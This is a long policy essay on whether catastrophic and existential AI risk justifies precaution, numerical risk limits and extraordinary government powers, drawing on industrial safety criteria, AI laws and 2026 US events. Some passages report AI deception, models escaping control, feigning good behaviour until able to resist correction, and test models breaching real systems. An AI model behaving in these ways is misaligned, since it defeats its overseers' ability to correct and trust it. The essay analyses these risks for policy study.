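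They combine this with the right to life. Human rights law requires states to avoid killing people and to protect them from foreseeable threats, even if those threats are not immediate. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, for example, the United Nations Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. Human rights law doesn't directly bind AI companies, but it requires states to control dangerous activities by companies on their territory.

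The argument is weakest where it extends precaution from the environment to AI. The committee explicitly endorsed precaution for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge contrary authorities, including a World Trade Organization panel that found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle, and a scholar who limits its reach in general international law to the environment. Their reading is therefore a plausible argument about how the law could develop, but not a settled account of what it now requires.

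If the duty exists, it would still leave governments a lot of freedom. The Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, which usually means the cheapest way to reach a given goal, but it doesn't specify how ambitious that goal should be. Druzin and colleagues also leave open what form AI regulation should take. A state could probably meet a duty to assess and reduce the danger without adopting maximin.

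They cite Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* in support, and say that he does not advocate cost-benefit analysis where there is a risk of catastrophe. That no longer describes his position well, because in 2024 he recommended roughly comparing costs and benefits to decide whether regulators should follow maximin at all.

In a 2022 handbook chapter that Druzin and colleagues quote, the legal scholar John McGinnis finds "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts do not agree that the danger exists, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in 2019 that applying the precautionary principle to AI would hold back economic growth, competitiveness and social progress.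 They think exaggerated fears lead to unnecessary barriers, but they do not oppose all regulation.

These are good reasons to weigh the downsides of precautions, but weaker reasons to take none, because a danger can be large even when people disagree about it. McGinnis's advice to wait also assumes that governments will still be able to act once they know more. With AI, that may depend on what they do now, such as requiring developers to keep a reliable way to shut down their systems.

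## How do existing safety rules treat rare, very large accidents?

Some governments limit the danger from chemical plants, dams and reactors with a *societal-risk criterion*, which limits how often an accident may kill a given number of people. If the allowed frequency falls faster than the death toll rises, the government is giving large accidents extra weight.

### The British and Dutch limits

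*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), contains the best-known British figure. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the case of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the danger there, and after some improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. HSE calls its criteria guidelines, and officials later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded this threshold.

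A Dutch decree published in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2004), gave three reference points: a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. Engineers describe such limits with a formula, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook, sets out:

yearly chance of N or more deaths ≤ C / N^α

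C sets how strict the limit is overall, and α sets how quickly it tightens as the death toll grows. The Dutch limit has a C of 0.001 and an α of 2. The British document gives only one figure, for 50 deaths, but HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major-hazard sites, extended it with an α of 1, which makes C equal to 0.01.

| Deaths | British limit, extended | Dutch limit |
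|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

On the extended British line, the number of deaths multiplied by the allowed frequency is always 0.01 a year. An accident that kills ten times as many people therefore has to be ten times as rare, which is consistent with simply counting expected deaths. Under the Dutch limit it has to be a hundred times as rare, so the Dutch limit, unlike the British line, treats 1,000 deaths in one explosion as worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents.

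TU Delft attributes this extra strictness to the public's aversion to large disasters, and describes another way to account for that aversion, proposed by Dutch flood experts. They add three times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the yearly toll varies, to the expected number of deaths. Suppose one hazard has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100. Both cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the first scores about 0.3 and the second about 3.

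Officials disagree about whether large accidents deserve this extra weight. The withdrawn British guide notes that research had questioned the practice, and tells inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, Dutch industrial limits give large death tolls extra weight, but Dutch cost-benefit analyses of flood defenses value every death equally. *Societal risk criteria*, a report by consultants at TÜV Rheinland, says that regulators' limits differ by a factor of more than 100 and questions the merits of a limit as restrictive as the Dutch one.

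Authorities had to compare a site's risk with the Dutch figures but could approve a site that exceeded them if they gave reasons. The binding limit was on individual risk, at one in a million a year for homes. According to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, a new planning law no longer requires authorities to calculate the full curve of frequencies and deaths, but they must still take account of the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. The law took effect in January 2024, but some local governments still use the old figures as a reference, for example in a municipal rule in Gemeenteblad (2026).

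Britain also gives large accidents some extra weight, but relies more on judgment. A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* tells inspectors that this judgment should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go." The withdrawn guide mentions a suggestion that companies facing the highest tolerable risks should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. At the 2008 value of £1.65 million per life, that would be up to £16.5 million for each death prevented.

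### What would the limits imply for extinction?

If the British line continued at the same slope to 8 billion deaths, the highest tolerable frequency would be 0.01 divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 800 billion a year. The Dutch formula would give about 1 in 6 × 10^22 a year. No regulator extends its line anywhere near that far, and HSE warns that its figure may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

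The British limit also applies to one site at a time. If 1,400 sites each just met it, Britain could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths every three or four years. Comparing AI with the whole industry instead of a single plant would therefore multiply the limit by 1,400, to about 1 in 570 million a year. The criterion does not specify which comparison is right.

No one could show that AI met the extended British limit. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out about particle colliders, an argument that a risk is this small is far more likely to contain a mistake than the catastrophe is to happen. Natural hazards also exceed the limit, by the superforecasters' estimate. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 from asteroids and similar hazards at 0.0043 percent, or about 1 in 1.8 million a year, which is more than 400,000 times the limit.

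The extrapolation is still informative, because if the superforecasters' estimate is anywhere near right, AI would fail the test by so much that the exact slope of the line hardly matters. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Spread evenly over the years from 2022, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, some 28,000 times even the laxer figure of 1 in 570 million.

Limits on individual risk apply to human extinction without extrapolation, because extinction would kill everyone. For risks imposed on the public, the UK's Health and Safety Executive sets the upper limit at a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per person a year. It normally rules out higher risks, whatever their benefits. It regards risks below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and tolerates those in between only if they are as low as reasonably practicable.

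The superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year falls in the middle range. The AI experts' 3 percent is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which exceeds the limit. The superforecasters' figure would also exceed it if all the danger fell within one decade. An ordinary British safety rule could therefore forbid the development of advanced AI or allow it with precautions, depending on whose forecast officials believed and when they expected the danger.

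This test ignores the size of the catastrophe, since a hazard to one village and a hazard to everyone can pose the same risk to each person. HSE does allow for stricter treatment, saying that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood of the risk being realised." But it also reports the objection that fixed limits can lead officials to plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality and to pay far too much for safety.

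### Reactors, asteroids and colliders

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For an average person living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. A similar goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from reactor operation to 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. The commission's staff also use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A hundred reactors that just met this benchmark would average one such accident a century.

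The commission also aims to keep the total risk to society from nuclear power comparable to or lower than the risk from other ways of generating electricity. But none of its goals has a limit that tightens with the number of deaths, as the Dutch limit does. US nuclear policy therefore sets a high standard of safety without giving a large accident more weight than its expected deaths.

Governments cannot prevent asteroids by regulation, so they concentrate on finding them. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020, a target that NASA missed. An international network of observatories issues a warning when an object more than about 10 meters wide has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. In early 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth briefly passed 3 percent, then fell almost to zero after further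 observations.

The 1 percent trigger serves a different purpose from the 1 in 800 billion figure, although it looks extremely lax in comparison. Governments use it to decide when to start preparing for a particular object, usually one that could destroy a city at most, and better observations soon show whether the alarm was justified. Observation can't reduce uncertainty about an AI system in the same way.

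Particle colliders are the closest precedent for AI, because people chose to build them and critics feared that they might destroy the Earth. Before the Brookhaven collider started in 2000, two groups of physicists estimated upper limits on the risk from the survival of the Moon and other bodies in space. High-energy particles called cosmic rays have been striking these bodies for billions of years without destroying them, so similar collisions in a machine are unlikely to be dangerous. CERN's 2008 safety review of its own collider also relied on this argument.

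In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to how the two groups of physicists judged their results. One group put the risk of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million and found this reassuring. With 6 billion people alive, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, and few people would approve a physics experiment that they expected to kill 120 bystanders. The other group's most cautious limit allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

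Kent compared these limits with existing radiation policy. Applied consistently, that policy would limit the chance of destroying the world to about 10^-15 a year, even without counting future generations. That is more than a thousand times stricter than the extended British figure. Allowing for future lives and for aversion to large disasters would make the limit stricter still.

Kent's figures of 120 and 60,000 are upper limits, not estimates of how many people the collider would kill. The second group also had theoretical reasons to think a catastrophe impossible. But Kent was right that physicists should have multiplied the tiny probability by the number of people at risk before calling the risk acceptable. This is the ordinary expected-value rule, and applying it consistently was enough to make the standard far stricter.

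Physicists' best evidence that colliders are safe is that similar collisions have occurred many times in nature without disaster. AI developers have no equivalent evidence, because nature has never produced a machine more capable than humans in every field.

### What US cost-benefit guidance says

*Circular A-4* (2023), issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget, is the main US guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. It has no separate decision rule for catastrophes. It quotes an executive order that allows an agency to adopt a regulation only if the agency reasonably determines that the benefits justify the costs, while recognizing that some of both are hard to quantify.

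An agency may know roughly how bad a catastrophe would be but not how much a rule would reduce its probability. It can then use *break-even analysis* to find the smallest reduction that would justify the rule's cost, as in the earlier calculations for AI spending. OMB's draft of the 2023 revision gave catastrophes as an example of where this method could be used.

In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) asked OMB to go further in its revision by widening the scope of analysis to include catastrophic and existential risks. *Incorporating Catastrophic Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* recommends that agencies describe scenarios for dangers they cannot quantify, in a format borrowed from environmental impact statements.

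The final version of November 2023 helped such cases mainly by giving more weight to future effects. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the 2003 version told agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The new version started at 2 percent and fell to 1.1 percent for effects about 140 years ahead.

On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the 2023 version of Circular A-4. OMB did so in February and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports. The 2003 version also recommends break-even analysis, so an agency can still use that method to study a rule against AI catastrophe, but the reinstatement brings back the 7 percent discount rate.

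The larger obstacle may be that agencies rarely attempt such an analysis. When Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022, no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of controlling hostile AI or preventing a bioterrorist attack. The Supreme Court had also allowed agencies to treat some small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero, which raises the problems philosophers have identified with cut-offs. Because Circular A-4 covers only formal regulations, Phillips-Robins wanted broader principles that would also tell agencies not to ignore a risk just because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

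### Where AI laws draw the line

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates "catastrophic risk" from the most advanced AI models. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

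The two thresholds are of similar size. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of $13.7 million per death, which puts 50 deaths at $685 million.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments modeled on California's law.

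California's threshold of 50 deaths is far below the tens of millions that Phillips-Robins would call a catastrophe. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the threshold requires. A legislator who wants to prevent extinction could still defend a low threshold, because an incident that killed 50 people would be a useful warning, and a developer that cannot keep control of a model in a small incident probably cannot do so in a large one.

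A company might treat every incident above the threshold alike. If AI disasters have a fat tail, as in the earlier invented example, it could then prevent nearly all of them while doing little to prevent extinction. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, urged governments and companies to distinguish clearly between catastrophic and existential risks from AI, but the state laws do not do so.

Requiring a single incident also leaves out a gradual loss of human control. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms slowly weaken society, and there might be no event that meets the definition until it is too late to recover.

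The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, *systemic risk*, with no minimum number of deaths. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU market through their reach, or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that measures the size of the training run rather than how dangerous the model is.

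A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the Act. Companies that follow it must examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also define in advance the level of risk they would accept. The code does not set that level, so one company could accept a chance of catastrophe that another would refuse.

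These laws specify how large a harm must be before the developer's duties apply, but they set no limit on its likelihood comparable to Britain's once in 5,000 years.

### Should AI have a numerical limit?

AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds*, which require more safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers *risk thresholds*, which would set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a model might be allowed to add no more than a set number of percentage points to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage.

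"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because a capability matters only if it leads to harm. But risk is much harder to measure. The paper therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help choose their capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on what a model can do. It also encourages regulators to work on risk thresholds, since a government has more legitimacy than a company to decide how much danger the public should bear.

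A hypothetical case shows why they hesitate. Suppose a regulator borrowed the extended British figure for 1,000 deaths and barred any model that would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack on that scale by more than 1 in 100,000. Two experts agree that the chance is now 1 percent. One thinks a new model would raise it to 1.1 percent, an increase 100 times the limit. The other thinks the model would raise it to 1.0005 percent, an increase of half the limit. Tests could show that the model answers laboratory questions well, but not how many would-be attackers exist or how many would succeed.

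Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to probabilities of extinction are even stronger here, because a legal limit could block a product on the basis of an unreliable number. A company might also choose whichever estimation method produced a passing score. But a capability threshold involves the same judgments, less visibly. Anyone who decides which questions about pathogens a model may answer has already judged how much danger is acceptable, and a stated risk threshold would at least let outsiders dispute that judgment.

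Nuclear engineers had seen too few core-damaging accidents to measure their rate directly, so they estimated it by breaking each accident into steps, such as a failed pump followed by a failed backup, and using records of how often each part failed. The same approach may work for some AI risks. Developers can already measure how often a model attempts a forbidden action and how often a monitor fails to catch it. A regulator could limit those rates long before anyone could justify a specific limit on the probability of extinction.

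## Do extreme AI risks justify extraordinary government powers?

A safety limit is useful only if someone can enforce it. For AI, enforcement could mean stopping a company from releasing its most advanced model. In spring 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan disagreed about whether governments should have such powers.

The dispute began with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because people have to build products from it and reorganize work around it. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories. Early AI use also looked shallow.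 In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

Thompson (2026) praised the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* and agreed that it fits much of the economic evidence. US unemployment was still below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he asked what would happen if the essay was wrong. Many technologists expect AI to become good enough at writing its own code that each model builds a better one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60 percent. Thompson contrasted this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into weapons or viruses.

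Thompson could understand a government that treated AI as normal and let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or one that treated AI as abnormal and created "extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market. He concluded that AI is abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan took this as support for extraordinary regulation, although Thompson did not specify which rules he wanted.

### What makes a measure extraordinary?

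In their reply, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three marks of an extraordinary measure:

- It acts on harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of the three marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary government testing before release fairly mild and export controls on chips modest. They object much more strongly to compulsory licenses for new models and to restrictions on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

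Their first mark also applies to some ordinary regulation, such as safety approval for new drugs. Whether their second mark applies depends on the danger. If a terrorist uses a model to design a weapon, a restriction on the developer burdens someone other than the culprit, but the developer is directly responsible if it loses control of its system.

### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They compare restrictions on AI with the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, which has required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort has been at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because its main techniques are public and rivals can match the leading models within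 months.

Training the most powerful AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, while running a finished model takes far fewer. Controls on chips could therefore delay a new and more dangerous system even if they could not stop an existing one from spreading. The delay might be short, though, since better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that developers need.

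Their second comparison is with encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can overestimate a new technology's dangers and underestimate its benefits. But society would have survived even if releasing encryption had been a mistake.

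Resilience has worked well against computer crime. When worms began spreading across the internet and causing billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved how they distributed patches, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend defending against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

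*AI as Normal Technology* calls some of these "no regret" policies, meaning they would help whatever happens with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also want to promote competition and open models to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. That advice has a serious weakness, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

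### What if the first failure is the last?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people could not learn to control superintelligence the way they learned to defend computers, by surviving attacks, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand, so they cannot be sure what goals a system will end up with. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, a system far more capable than humans, with almost any goal other than human welfare, would take the resources that people need to live.

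Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Governments would monitor advanced chips, ban research that makes AI more efficient and, as a last resort, destroy illegal data centers by force.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but call this an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a system's internal workings and limiting its access so that one failure does not give it control of everything.

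The two sides disagree mainly about whether developers can learn to control stronger systems by working with weaker ones. If so, gradual testing could work for AI as it has for aircraft. But if a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to resist correction, its good record will be misleading. Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that this must happen, so their argument does not justify near certainty about extinction. It does show that resilience is a better answer to misuse than to loss of control, because resilience depends on survivors who can still correct their mistakes.

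Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their forecast as the median outcome, which leaves room for much worse ones. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that AI is normal technology and thinks that, if it isn't, it has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. That person agrees with the forecast but still puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, the figure in Jones's baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation because they consider such probabilities baseless. But they also hold that a policy should be helpful, or at least harmless, even if its assumptions are wrong, and promoting open models may not meet that standard.

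*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that businesses will adopt AI slowly, but it allows for sudden advances in what AI can do. AI solving a Millennium Prize problem decades before most researchers expected therefore weakens the forecast less than it might seem. The bigger problem is that some dangers do not depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use a new model without waiting for businesses to reorganize. The company that builds the model can too. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in summer 2026, models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reached real-world systems. Most got in by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, so basic precautions would have helped, but this happened while the developers were still testing what the models could do.

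### What the US government did in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability would help determine which models were covered. The order stated that it did not authorize compulsory licensing. It also included measures much like those Kapoor and Narayanan want, such as a clearinghouse to coordinate software repairs and better access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

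Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably identify users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The department probably relied on its power to require an export license by letter, without public consultation. It had used this power to block chip sales to China but never to control access to an AI model.

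The two sides described the danger differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

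The letter had all three marks of an extraordinary measure. It was a response to anticipated attacks, it cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and it bypassed ordinary rulemaking. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the withdrawal hurt people defending computer systems. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the withdrawal also led some foreign governments to doubt they could depend on American AI.

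Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on June 30. While they were in force, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of US companies, apparently at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only."

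These events support Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that mild controls can quickly lead to stronger ones. They are weaker evidence against Thompson, because a badly run restriction does not show that a well-run one would fail. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to create a process with clear standards. Such a law would remove the third mark of an extraordinary measure but leave the first. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how Congress designs the law, which is a reason to examine its proposal carefully.

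### The cyberattacks that followed

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses were not yet reliable enough. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by late November the agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were combining freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to others. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

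This is good evidence for resilience. Withdrawing the newest American models would not have disabled open models that attackers already had. A supporter of restrictions could reply that attackers had those models only because governments had let companies release them, but preventing those releases would have required many countries to act together.

The attacks also show that resilience is hard to achieve. Security experts had recommended the same precautions for years, but many organizations had not taken them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the patient coordination their approach requires. By December, some security companies were turning away clients because they could not keep up with the attacks, according to a report described in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026). Others in the industry disagreed.

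AI was helping defenders too. The maintainers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). But the time for repairs was shrinking. After two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, the NCSC urged organizations on December 1 to repair flaws within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

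A short restriction can make resilience more effective. Suppose open models will match a new system in four months, but hospitals need six months to repair the flaws it can find. If access were limited to defenders for the first two months, and open models then took another four months to catch up, the hospitals would finish in time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early access for defenders can help in this way, but they object to relying on restrictions as the main defense.

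### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think even discussing extraordinary measures does harm by drawing attention away from problems such as biased decisions and misinformation. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," as *Big Bang, Low Bar* reports.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this idea in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five news items about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style the same across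 groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
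| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two changes in the first row and the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

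The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people stop worrying about present harms, but they don't show what happens when attention is limited. Participants can rate two dangers highly at once, while a legislature that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open how talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Testing this would require records of how legislators and funders divided their time and money before and after extinction became a prominent topic.

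Officials justified the American measures of June 2026 mainly by the danger of hacking, not extinction. The executive order determined which models it covered by their hacking ability, and Sacks defended the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as protection against a cyberweapon. A government can therefore claim extraordinary powers over AI without accepting any argument about human extinction.

### Which measures need an exceptional rule?

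The measures that people propose for AI differ greatly in what they cost and how easily a government could undo them.

| Measure | Main costs | How easily a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Paperwork and some legal costs | Easily |
| Stronger computer security and DNA screening | Public money and continuing work | Easily, though past spending is lost |
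| Government testing before release | Short delays and the cost of expert staff | Easily |
| Compulsory licenses | Longer delays and less competition | By changing the law |
| Limits on open-weight models | Less outside research and more concentrated power | Easily, whereas a release is permanent |
| Emergency withdrawal of a model | Sudden disruption and lost trust | In days or weeks, though trust may take longer to return |
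| International ban on more powerful AI | Lost growth and cures, and intrusive inspections | By agreement, but nobody could recover the lost years |

The first three measures do not require an exceptional decision rule. Suppose incident reporting cost the United States $100 million a year for ten years. Under the earlier calculation, which counts only American lives, it would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. Even if the risk of extinction were zero, it could pass a cost-benefit test by preventing smaller accidents.

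If the danger is large enough, ordinary decision rules can also justify licenses and limits on open models. Nobody can take back an open release, so a short delay preserves the option of deciding later, which is the kind of precaution Sunstein recommends. Ordinary rules can justify emergency withdrawal when there is good evidence of an urgent danger.

Even a ban on AI could pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose it cost the United States 5 percent of GDP, or about $1.55 trillion, every year for a decade. To be worth that much in American lives saved, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.46 percentage points. Someone who accepted the AI experts' estimate of 3 percent might support the ban if it removed about a sixth of the risk, but someone who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would reject it even if it removed all of the risk. If the ban also delayed cures that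 would have cut the yearly death rate by 0.1 percentage points throughout the decade, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by a further percentage point.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, ordinary expected value supports a ban, without any exceptional decision rule. People who think extinction is far less likely would need another reason, such as maximin or the value of future generations, to accept the same ban.

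A government could also prepare strong measures without using them yet. Congress could specify what evidence would justify withdrawing a model, require prompt court review and make each order expire unless officials renewed it. Such a law would impose little burden outside an emergency, and it would give officials a better option than a letter like the one Anthropic received on June 12.
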